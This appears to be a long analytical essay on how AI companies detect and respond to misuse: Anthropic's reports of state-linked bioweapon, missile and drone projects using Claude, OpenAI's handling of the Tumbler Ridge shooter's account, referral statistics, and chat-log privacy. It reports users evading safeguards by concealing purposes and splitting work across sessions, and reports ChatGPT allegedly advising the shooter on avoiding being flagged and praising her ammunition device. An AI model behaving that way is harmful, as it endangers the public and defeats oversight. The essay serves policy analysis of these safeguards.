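Anthropic does not rate how much its model helped here. Of the three virus cases, this one seems to involve the most substantial help, because a recent model both planned the research and wrote it up. But the result was a proposal, which specialists at such a laboratory could presumably have written themselves, so the main benefit may have been the time they saved.

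### Venoms and toxins

The other two biology cases involved substances that cannot spread from person to person. One researcher built an atlas of venom peptides (short chains of the building blocks of proteins) and a program to optimise them. The stated goal was to find new painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the atlas also included structures suited to causing paralysis. The other researcher redesigned several toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the identities of some of the toxins and viral proteins vague in progress reports.

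Anthropic's biology classifier allowed most of this work because it is designed to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these researchers were experts studying new compounds. Anthropic banned the accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions, so a researcher with the same project in a supported country might have been able to continue.

The company had already identified this gap. Its February assessment distinguished individuals or small groups making known weapons from better-resourced teams, some with expert backing, making new ones. Classifiers, staff checks on exempted users and other measures addressed the danger from known weapons. For new weapons, the summary listed only continued monitoring of the models' capabilities. Anthropic rated this risk as low but with "substantial uncertainty".

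### The conventional-weapons cases

Software for weapons presents a similar problem, since a guidance program can have much in common with a civilian autopilot. Anthropic reported six cases.

| Location | Work | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Yemen | Guided rocket and longer-range missiles | The group carried out a live test |
| China | System to intercept torpedoes | Claude helped write a proposal of more than 200 pages, then criticised it in the role of a hostile reviewer |
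| Russia | Swarm of attack drones | The design let drones select targets, including people, and attack without human approval |
| China | Software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences | The user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan |
| Russia | Buying goods with civilian and military uses | Requests for prices and suppliers looked mundane one at a time |
| China | Intelligence on microwave and other directed-energy weapons | The user prepared briefings for restricted circulation to senior officials |

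The Russian drone team shows how easily a reviewer could miss weapons work. Eight of the nine accounts Anthropic linked to the team contained only ordinary freelance jobs, so a reviewer who checked one at random would probably have found nothing about weapons.

The case in northern Yemen came closest to physical use. A group there was working on a guided rocket, a multi-stage ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. Anthropic does not name the group, but McPhillips and Volz, in the *New York Times* article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, both infer from the context that it was the Iran-backed Houthi movement.

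The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of human software engineers. Claude helped write and test the software that steers and stabilises a vehicle in flight. The group ran several instances of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research, and a third reviewing the first one's code.

Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group concealed what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions, so no single session revealed the whole project.

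The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours members of the group were asking Claude to help work out what had gone wrong. These questions are strong evidence that the project had moved beyond simulation. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon, but it could see only part of the programme.

Anthropic banned the accounts and shared information about the threat with public and private partners, but the group had already built simulation tools that it could run offline, without Claude. The company has since introduced classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives. These should catch more of the obvious requests, though requests that are disguised or split into smaller ones will remain difficult to detect.

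### Thirty-five research efforts

Finding cases like these one at a time doesn't show how common they are, so Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity it associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 separate research efforts. It described most as ordinary civilian science and some as having notable dual-use potential.

McPhillips reports all 35 efforts as potentially concerning, which overstates the finding. Anthropic did not publish how many of them it found concerning. The share would be about 14% if the number was 5 and about 43% if it was 15.

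Starting with institutions can turn up projects whose wording would never trigger a classifier. But it works only if Anthropic can connect an account to an institution, so it misses anyone who has hidden that connection well. The sweep also provides no comparison with universities or military laboratories in permitted countries, where similar research may be just as common.

### The 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse

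Anthropic has much more data on hacking. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised the user's activity on each account and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, which gave them 13,873 observations.

Anthropic scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their components, so one zero makes the whole score zero. If an inexperienced user with no bad intentions accidentally creates a program that can spread by itself from computer to computer, the components might be 0, 30 and 30. Multiplying them gives 0, but adding them gives 60. Adding makes sense because the company would want to know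 about this account. The score measures how much attention an account deserves, not how likely an attack is to succeed.

The user's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. What users asked for was more informative. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move through a network after breaking in had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. This suggests that a monitoring system should give more weight to the task than to how expert the user sounds.

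The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also selected accounts that had enough detail to classify, so a change in what investigators can document could produce the same rise.

Suppose there are 200 riskier users and 200 less risky ones in each half of the year. In the first half, investigators document 50 of the riskier users and 100 of the others, so 33% of their cases involve riskier users. In the second half, better tools let them document 125 of the riskier users and, again, 100 of the others. The share rises to 56%, although the mix of users has not changed.

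Guru and colleagues cite a shift towards activity inside victims' networks to support their interpretation, but this evidence comes from the same selected accounts. They also conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing, which may be true but can't be established from a selected group of banned accounts.

### The argument for vetting users

Anthropic uses the biology cases to argue that testing and classifiers are not enough. Tests can show that a model can help with dangerous research, but not that anyone would use it that way. In September 2025, Anthropic had already cautioned that quiz scores were not enough to judge biological risk, and called for evaluations that involve real people and resemble the feared situation.

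The new cases provide some of this missing evidence by showing that scientists at real institutions want Claude's help with sensitive research and will break Anthropic's rules to get it. The cases do not establish how much uplift Claude gave them.

The argument about classifiers is stronger. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, a secret Soviet biological weapons programme with thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If such people used an AI assistant, they could describe their purpose honestly and still be helping to build a weapon. Anthropic adds that an openly stated wish to do harm often suggests an unsophisticated user.

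Suppose that 1,000 specialists ask for help with similar dual-use experiments and that 2 of them work for a weapons programme. If all 1,000 write in the same way, no classifier that reads only the text can tell them apart. On average, it would block the same share of harmless specialists as dangerous ones, so stopping half of the dangerous ones would mean blocking half of the harmless ones too.

Anthropic therefore wants to keep filters on the most dangerous content and offer advanced biology help only to users it has vetted. It would check their accounts and institutions and keep enough data to notice misuse. It had begun restricting access before it published the cases. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that protein design and other biology research abilities were not generally available in the company's most capable model. Anthropic has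 a similar programme for people who defend computer networks.

Vetting would help with the five biology cases, since an accurate location check would have excluded all of these users. However, such a check doesn't assess users' intentions. It would reject a vaccine researcher in an excluded country but could approve a scientist in a permitted country who was unknowingly working for a weapons programme. Resellers also use stolen credentials from legitimate companies, so Anthropic would have to keep monitoring accounts after approving them.

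Strict default limits affect many people who pose no danger. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post on Cremieux's website from June 2026, an anonymous biologist complained that Claude Fable 5's safeguards at release could block questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The post is one critic's account and doesn't measure how often this happened. Still, vetting users is a reasonable answer only if the limits for everyone else are narrow.

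### What outside experts made of the biology cases

Anthropic showed the report to some experts before releasing it. One was Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes. He told the *Times* that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. He wants companies to limit such capabilities to trusted researchers.

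Weber went further than Anthropic, which calls the people involved working scientists and does not claim they meant harm. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said Anthropic did not know whether anyone intended to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, but found it concerning that a military institution was doing such work.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more cautious, telling Gounder that the cases do not show what connection, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. The pathogens are current threats to public health, and the US military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops. To judge a project, Koblentz would look at the researcher's publications, the institution, its funding, and any other evidence that the country has a weapons programme. Conversations with Claude contain only some of this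 information.

Koblentz agreed that efforts to get around Anthropic's controls could indicate secrecy, but said scientists may simply want the best tools. Another expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, said the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers trying to get the same help as colleagues in the United States and Europe.

This objection is a good one because in a country where Claude is unavailable, a person studying malaria drugs has to hide their location just as a weapons developer does. If every user there does so, hiding it doesn't change the odds that a user is dangerous. The request to keep toxins vague in progress reports is somewhat better evidence, because a researcher doesn't need to do that to reach Claude, although scientists also keep unpublished work from rivals.

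The classifier blocked the chikungunya application and kept the bird flu researcher off the stronger models. In the other three cases, Claude gave substantial help before Anthropic banned the accounts. Some coverage, however, gave the impression that Anthropic had stopped all five projects in progress. Gounder's newsletter, for example, states that the company "blocked five concerning chats".

Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching the activity and publishing it, but stressed that it did both voluntarily. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes him as saying that the public needs to know that the most powerful models are being reviewed for serious national security risks. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of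 its AI that could have*, an Associated Press story, that companies are having to make value judgements for society as a whole without democratic oversight.

Both concerns apply to these cases. Anthropic decided which research was suspicious, which governments to tell and what the public could know. It withheld the scientists' names and countries because identifying them could put them at risk. That was sensible, but independent experts therefore cannot look up the researchers' publications or funding, as Koblentz would want to do.

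### Activity that Anthropic cannot see

Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and new, and says they are not typical misuse, so readers cannot use them to estimate how often its safeguards fail. For example, the classifier let through most of the work in three of the five biology cases, but this does not mean that it misses 60% of dangerous research. The cases also support a policy that Anthropic had already adopted, which is a reason to have an outside reviewer see the cases it left out.

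Some customers have zero-data-retention arrangements, under which the provider does not store the content of their conversations. This can protect confidential business or medical information. Claude can still refuse a dangerous request when it arrives, but investigators cannot go back and read what the user asked earlier, which is the kind of history they used to understand the Yemen and bird flu cases.

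Anthropic learned about the chikungunya platform only because some of the activity took place outside its usual zero-retention channel. If the developers had been more careful, the company might have seen little more than isolated refusals. Even after the bans, the platform's customers kept reaching Claude through partners with zero-retention arrangements. Anthropic now argues that access to advanced biology should require some data retention. That would make misuse easier to trace, but legitimate laboratories would have to trust the company with unpublished research.

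Retention would not cover work that people do on other models. The developer of the Chinese air-defence software used Claude alongside a model on an internal network, where Anthropic could not read the conversations or ban the user.

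## The Tumbler Ridge shooter's banned ChatGPT account

In June 2025, OpenAI considered telling the Canadian police about a teenager who had been describing gun violence to ChatGPT. The decision was more urgent than those in Anthropic's weapons and biology cases, which Anthropic had time to follow through documents, institutions and linked accounts. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. Eight months later the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 in British Columbia.

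### From the flag to the shooting

Over several days, Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account. The reason was "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit quoted in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

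Staff then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper that also drew on the *Journal*'s report. Some thought the messages pointed to real-world violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the authorities. The leaders decided against it, and the company only closed the account.

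Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it did not detect her, and the company discovered the account only after her name became public.

On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an education assistant before killing herself. About two dozen other people were hurt.

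OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. According to the provincial government, the company had a previously arranged meeting with provincial officials the day after the shooting and did not mention the account. It asked them for an RCMP contact a day later.

### The old threshold and the new one

OpenAI explained its decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, on 26 February, two days after he and other ministers met the company. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" at the time of the ban. CityNews' *Family of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim files civil claim against OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already told a radio station that a referral required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical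 harm to others".

A threat can be credible without being imminent. Someone who spends days describing shootings but names no school or date may be dangerous and still not meet the standard of an imminent threat. Banning the account makes it difficult to wait for more evidence, because the user can move to a new account or another company's product. OpenAI banned the account without a referral, so it lost sight of a person its own staff were worried about and gave nobody else a reason to investigate.

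The new criteria still require an imminent and credible risk, but O'Leary wrote that reviewers can now find such a risk even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. OpenAI says that under these rules it would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today.

The standard has hardly changed, but reviewers need to see less of a plan before they can apply it. The letter does not explain which features of the conversations would now be enough for a referral. OpenAI's claim about what it would do today is also hard to test, because everyone at the company knows what the user went on to do. OpenAI could test it more fairly by mixing these conversations with those of 50 other banned users and giving them all to reviewers who did not recognise any of them. The new criteria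 would look useful if the reviewers referred Van Rootselaar and 3 of the others, but not if they referred her and 40 of the others, since they would then be referring most of the users they reviewed.

OpenAI had started refining the criteria with outside experts "several months" before the letter, which suggests that the work began before the shooting. In the letter, OpenAI does not mention rechecking accounts it had already banned for violence. If the new criteria were in place by January, applying them to the previous year's bans might have identified this account in time. This would have taken fairly little work, since reviewers had already narrowed the list.

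O'Leary also promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on how sensitive the automated systems are to signs of violence.

### How OpenAI reviews violent conversations

On 28 April 2026 OpenAI published a fuller description of how flagged conversations pass from reviewers to investigators and, in the most serious cases, to the police. The investigators assess the overall risk using what OpenAI calls structured criteria. OpenAI still does not report most bans, including those for violence, to the police.

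Structured criteria generally mean that every investigator considers the same list of factors, such as whether the person has access to a weapon. This makes two people reading the same file more likely to reach the same conclusion, and it leaves a record of their reasons. OpenAI has not published its list. Nor has it explained in its post who decides when investigators want to call the police and their superiors do not, as the *Journal* reported happened in June 2025.

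OpenAI has added some options between banning a user and calling the police. In July 2026, it began alerting parents who have linked their account to their child's if it deactivates the child's account over violence (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). OpenAI had no parental controls in June 2025, when Van Rootselaar may still have been under 18. Such an alert reaches people who know the user and can check the house for a gun, but only if the teenager has agreed to link the accounts.

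### The dispute over who decided

Victims and their families allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. Complaints filed in September 2026 also allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled that recommendation. One complaint alleges that the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone who reported to him was responsible, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, approved the decision. It makes this allegation "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiffs believe it but do not claim to know it directly.

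Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved, and that public relations played no part. The investigators and the legal department report to Kwon. In November, Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, told a British public inquiry into the 2024 Southport murders that experts on the legal team make these judgement calls, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. In his statement, Kwon denied much about how OpenAI reached the decision, but not that some employees wanted to call the police.

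Their disagreement does not prove negligence. When a dozen people discuss a borderline case, a few will usually favour reporting it, and they will look prescient if an attack follows. It would help to know how often OpenAI staff had urged a referral without success, and what those users went on to do. In May 2026 the *Journal* reported further disagreement inside the company, including over a Tennessee case that OpenAI referred and a Texas case that it did not. Publishing the differences between pairs of cases like these, without identifying anyone, would be a good way for OpenAI to explain its criteria.

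### The arithmetic of rare dangerous users

In an invented example, an assistant has a billion users, 100 of whom are planning violence. A classifier catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else.

This classifier is excellent by most standards, but it wrongly flags 0.01% of the 999,999,900 users who are not dangerous, or about 100,000 people. Only 90 of the 100,090 flagged users, or 0.09%, are dangerous. If the company passed every flag to the police, they would have to investigate about 1,100 people for each one who was planning violence.

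Human review greatly improves these odds. Suppose the first reviewers dismiss 99% of the harmless users and keep 80% of the dangerous ones. Suppose investigators then examine the remaining users more closely, dismissing 95% of the harmless ones and keeping 90% of the dangerous ones.

| Stage | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 999,999,900 | 0.00001% |
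| After the classifier | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| After the first review | 72 | 1,000 | 6.7% |
| After the investigation | 65 | 50 | 57% |

The company now reports 115 people to the police, and more than half of them are dangerous. At ten minutes per case, the first review of flags takes about 16,700 hours, a year's work for eight people. If the same number of flags arrived every week, the company would need more than 400 full-time reviewers.

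Reviewers cannot catch the 10 dangerous users the classifier missed, because nobody sees their conversations. The reviewers and investigators in the example also wrongly dismiss 25 others, so 35 of the original 100 go unreported. Some attackers never mention their plans to an assistant, and the table doesn't include them.

The figures are also optimistic, because they assume the investigation catches mistakes the first reviewers made. Both groups read much the same text. If a first reviewer mistook a novelist's account of a killer's thoughts for a real threat, the investigator may well do the same. If the investigation removed only half of the remaining harmless users instead of 95%, the company would report 65 dangerous people and 500 harmless ones, and only about one report in nine would be right.

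The facts that would separate the two groups are often not in the conversation. A relative may know that the user has bought a gun, and a school may have received complaints about threats. A company's reviewers can read every message and still not know these things.

Companies get little feedback on whether they judged a user correctly. If police visit a user and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one, or the user may never have been dangerous. OpenAI learned that it had misjudged Van Rootselaar only because she carried out an attack.

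Suppose that in the same example, more flexible criteria lead the first reviewers to pass on 90% of the dangerous users instead of 80%, but also 3% of the harmless ones instead of 1%. Nine more dangerous people would then be investigated, along with 2,000 more harmless people. If only the company's own investigators see the extra cases, the main drawbacks are the time spent on them and some loss of privacy. Sending all the extra cases to the police would mean reporting more than 200 harmless people for each additional dangerous one.

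This arithmetic is a strong argument against reporting every flagged user, but a much weaker one in the Tumbler Ridge case. The classifier had already flagged the account, and trained staff had read the conversations and argued for a referral. In the invented example, a user who is still flagged after the first review has a 6.7% chance of being dangerous. The true figure for Van Rootselaar's account is unknown, but many people would think that even a 6.7% chance of a mass shooting justified a phone call.

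### Should OpenAI have told the police?

Riedman, who writes a newsletter on school security and AI, is among those who think OpenAI should have alerted the police. Riedman stresses that the automated system had worked and that employees had recommended contacting the police, but managers only closed the account. Riedman also speculates that OpenAI's value as a company gave it a reason to avoid attention.

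A better argument for a referral is that a company and the police have different roles. OpenAI did not need to establish that the user would attack anyone. The police could have checked whether there were guns in the home, spoken to the family, and compared the conversations with anything they already knew. If a company waits until the evidence in a chat is conclusive, it prevents other people from adding their own evidence.

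Privacy rules do not seem to have prevented OpenAI from giving the user's details to the authorities. British Columbia says in its lawsuit that OpenAI had the user's name, email address and approximate location, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The company's privacy policy for users outside the United States and the European Union already let it decide whether to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public.

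Altman later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. David Eby, then premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as DW reported.

It is much less certain that a call to police in June 2025, eight months before the shooting, would have prevented it. The province argues that it could have. Officers might have found weapons or persuaded the family to get help, but they might also have read the same messages, found no target or date, and closed the file.

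OpenAI said it held back because alerting the police more broadly could cause unintended harm. An unexpected visit from armed officers can terrify someone who is mentally ill and may put them in danger. OpenAI's estimates imply that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If even a small fraction of them mentioned violence, there would be many alarming conversations to review. Reviewers would also need to recognise fiction, and Moore and colleagues found that a model's flags for violent thoughts are often wrong.

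A case in DeLand, Florida, shows how little text can lead to an arrest. A school's monitoring software raised an alarm after a 13-year-old allegedly asked ChatGPT "how to kill my friend in the middle of class", according to Gizmodo's *Teen Arrested After Asking ChatGPT How to Kill His Friend, Police Say*. The school had to take the question seriously because a child in the same room might have been in danger. But if companies reported every such question from a billion users, the police would spend much of their time on bad jokes and outbursts of anger.

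Widespread reporting could also discourage people from asking for help. The AZB's *AI Chatbot Crime Confessions Raise Questions Over Privacy and Legal Responsibility* cites an Australian study that found children may be more comfortable telling a chatbot about sexual abuse than telling a responsible adult. A user with violent thoughts who expects a visit from the police may stop mentioning those thoughts, so neither the assistant nor a reviewer can respond. Nobody knows how many people would react this way.

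These objections apply mainly to a rule to report every alarming message. They are weaker against reporting only the few cases where trained reviewers have read everything and believe the threat is real. Based on what is publicly known, Van Rootselaar's account was one of those cases, and OpenAI should have told the police. Legislators in Canada and the United States have proposed requiring such reports by law. Given the arithmetic, the threshold they choose will probably matter a great deal.

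Tim Marple worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now helps run Maiden Labs, a nonprofit that studies AI risks. He wants someone other than the companies to make the decision. He told Bond that the only people examining the safety systems are those who make money from them. An outside authority could check how often a company overrules its own investigators, though it would have no easier time identifying dangerous users.

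### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by then, so this is roughly one referral for every 5 million users.

OpenAI said that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not say how many had led to arrests, which countries they concerned, or how the number compared with earlier quarters. A single figure cannot show whether referrals rose, and a rise could come from the looser criteria, better detection, more users or more danger.

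OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no count of the company's own referrals over violence. It lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026, but in those cases the authorities approached OpenAI. In the same six months, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation. An abusive image is evidence of an offence in itself, so a reviewer who recognises one does not have to predict what the user will do next.

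OpenAI gave two examples of successful referrals. One concerned a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who, over two months, allegedly discussed plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

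His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If the replies are missing, the evidence has a serious weakness, because a reader needs both sides of the conversation to tell whether a violent message was the user's own idea, an answer to a question from the assistant, or the next line of a story they were writing together.

OpenAI's other example was a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida, in which it told the FBI about a man who had written to ChatGPT in March about killing his ex-girlfriend. He pleaded guilty in August to charges that included written threats to kill and received eight years' probation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*.

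Anthropic also makes referrals. In September its reviewers reported a Florida woman who had told Claude that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. According to the arrest report, she mentioned a new gun the next day. She described the conversation as a diary, and prosecutors may have to show that it counts as a threat under a Florida law on messages that another person could view. Her case is close to the line between venting and planning. Her mention of a gun gave Anthropic good reason to report her, but it does not prove that she committed a crime.

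In August Anthropic told the San Francisco police about a user who had threatened its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle. The police did not arrest the user, and prosecutors brought no charges. Tom's Hardware found no referrals in Anthropic's report on government requests, because that report, like OpenAI's page, counts only requests from the authorities.

The few cases that reached the news are not enough to judge how accurate referrals are, because arrests attract reporters, while a police visit to an innocent novelist usually goes unrecorded. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, with data on violence prevention. According to Rijo, it has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. The most useful figures would be how many referrals the police considered justified and how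 many users OpenAI investigated but did not report.

OpenAI also announced in October that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation if a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly. ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and give teenagers less practical information about weapons. Ending a conversation stops the assistant from reinforcing the user's fixation, but it also shortens the record a reviewer would use to judge the user. It therefore works best if the flag still reaches a person.

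### The lawsuits and the chat logs

The family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old severely injured at the school, filed a civil claim in March 2026 accusing OpenAI of failing to raise the alarm and of designing ChatGPT to "mirror and affirm user emotions". Seven families sued in the United States in April. Thirty more people who had been at the school, including students and teachers, sued in September. Eby blamed the new lawsuits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

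British Columbia then sued OpenAI and Altman in California. It wants the company to help pay for a new school and make ChatGPT safer, as Tom's Hardware and Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reported. The province's complaint also criticises OpenAI's guidelines for ChatGPT's behaviour, which advised it to "assume best intentions". The province has since changed government. In November the departing attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked the incoming premier to confirm that the lawsuit would continue.

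Other governments have also sued over violence. Florida sued in June, and its attorney general is conducting a separate criminal investigation into OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Eight US states followed in October, alleging among other things that ChatGPT helps users plan mass shootings, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*.

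Reports on Van Rootselaar's conversations suggest that ChatGPT failed as a product too. In September, *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had vividly described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom and advised her on how to avoid being flagged. In November, the magazine reported that ChatGPT had called a 3D-printed ammunition device she had made "super cute" and later suggested improvements to it. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026) dates the gun-related conversations to the months before the shooting.

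Any conversations that took place after June 2025 must have been on an account other than the banned one. OpenAI says it did not know about the shooter's second account until after the attack. New criteria for contacting the police could have made a difference only if OpenAI's classifiers flagged these conversations, because otherwise no reviewer would have read them. If they were flagged, a reviewer applying the new criteria might have contacted the police even without connecting the account to the earlier ban.

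On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered the release of the chat logs. OpenAI had argued for keeping them sealed, citing privacy law and the continuing police investigation. The judge noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for the logs to be sealed, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She allowed only narrow redactions, including the removal of tactical advice about explosives and other weapons. People outside OpenAI should therefore be able to compare the conversations with the threshold the company applied, though unlike OpenAI's reviewers in June 2025, they will know about the attack.

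## The AOL search log release and police keyword warrants

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of about 658,000 of its users without asking them, after replacing their names with numbers. By contrast, lawyers argued about privacy and what to black out before a judge released Jesse Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT.

The file held some 20 million queries from March to May of that year, about a third of one per cent of AOL's data for the period, according to Schneier's *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data*. AOL soon withdrew the file and apologised, as iTnews reported in *AOL user identified from search records*, but other people already had copies.

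### How reporters found searcher 4417749

In the *New York Times* article *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, Barbaro and Zeller (2006) traced one of the numbers to a real person. Over three months this user had made hundreds of searches, including some that would not identify anybody, such as "numb fingers", "60 single men" and "dog that urinates on everything". Other queries, which Battelle (2006) reprinted in *NYT Finds An AOL Searcher*, were more helpful for identifying the user, who had looked for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, several people with the surname Arnold, and homes sold in a named housing development in the same county.

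The reporters found Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn with three dogs. "Those are my searches," she said when a reporter read part of the list to her.

Arnold often looked up her friends' illnesses, so a stranger with her log could easily have concluded that she was seriously ill. The Bing researchers also had trouble recognizing searches made on behalf of relatives, but their mistakes only made a statistic less accurate, while a mistake about a named woman could affect how an employer or insurer treats her.

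In its *Request for Investigation and Complaint for Injunctive Relief*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked the US Federal Trade Commission to act against AOL, alleging unfair and deceptive trade practices.

### Why removing names does not make a log anonymous

Anyone holding the AOL file could have repeated what the reporters did:

1. Collect every query with the same number. AOL had given each user one number for the whole period, so the file kept a person's searches together.
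2. Pick out the queries that suggest where the person lives, what they are called or whom they know. Many people search for their own name.
3. Look for people who fit all the clues, using a phone book or property records.
4. Confirm the match, for instance by telephoning.

Once someone matches a user number to a named person, every other query under that number is linked to that person too, including queries that gave no clue to the person's identity.

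It takes only a few clues to identify a user, because their effects multiply. Suppose a user's searches point to a town of 12,000 in a country of 300 million. If one resident in 500 has the surname that keeps appearing in the searches, about 24 people remain. If one resident in 50 lives in the housing development the searches mention, we would expect about 0.5 people (24/50) to match all three clues by chance.

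The same calculation also works in bits, each of which halves the number of candidates. Picking one person out of 300 million takes log₂(300,000,000), or about 28.2 bits. The town provides 14.6 bits, the surname 9.0 and the development 5.6, for a total of 29.2. Adding them treats the clues as independent, but they are not quite independent because relatives share surnames and often live near each other. A reporter might therefore narrow the search only to a household and need a few more calls to identify the person.

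AOL could have given each user a new number every day. That would have separated the searches for the surname from those for the housing development, but it would also have made the file useless for research like the Bing drug studies, which depended on linking searches made weeks apart. Daily numbers would not have protected someone who typed their own name and an illness in a single query. Deleting names from the queries would have left the town and the housing development in the file.

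Conversations with an assistant are harder to anonymize than search logs, because users describe their jobs, families and health at length. Anthropic still holds the original conversations even where Clio's privacy layers keep such details from researchers.

### Who inside a company can read conversations

Safety monitoring requires some employees, such as OpenAI's reviewers and the few Anthropic staff who can see Clio's safety results, to read what users write. Descriptions of flagged conversations can also reach the press, as happened with the requests for poisons. The public learned something important from those descriptions, but they also disclosed what users had written in private.

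Users may also worry about employees who don't work on safety. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists use to edit genes. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

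Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (*The New York Times*, September 2026). If both statements are true, they rule out the two most obvious routes from Copenhagen to the announcement. But Anthropic's threat investigators can still read a biologist's conversations, as they did in the virus cases.

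Two groups searching similar data can also find the same enzyme independently. No published evidence shows that anyone at Anthropic opened the Copenhagen team's chats, but the researchers cannot check. A tamper-proof record of each time an employee opens a conversation would let an outside auditor find out in an afternoon, without reading any of the science.

### Keyword warrants

A keyword warrant orders a search company to identify everyone who searched for a particular term during a set period. Police usually begin with a suspect instead, and ask a court for permission to search that person's records. US police have used keyword warrants to investigate a series of bombings in Texas and other crimes, according to The Independent's *Police are finding suspects based on their online searches*. Google does not publish how many it receives, as Dagens notes in *Key search warrants*.

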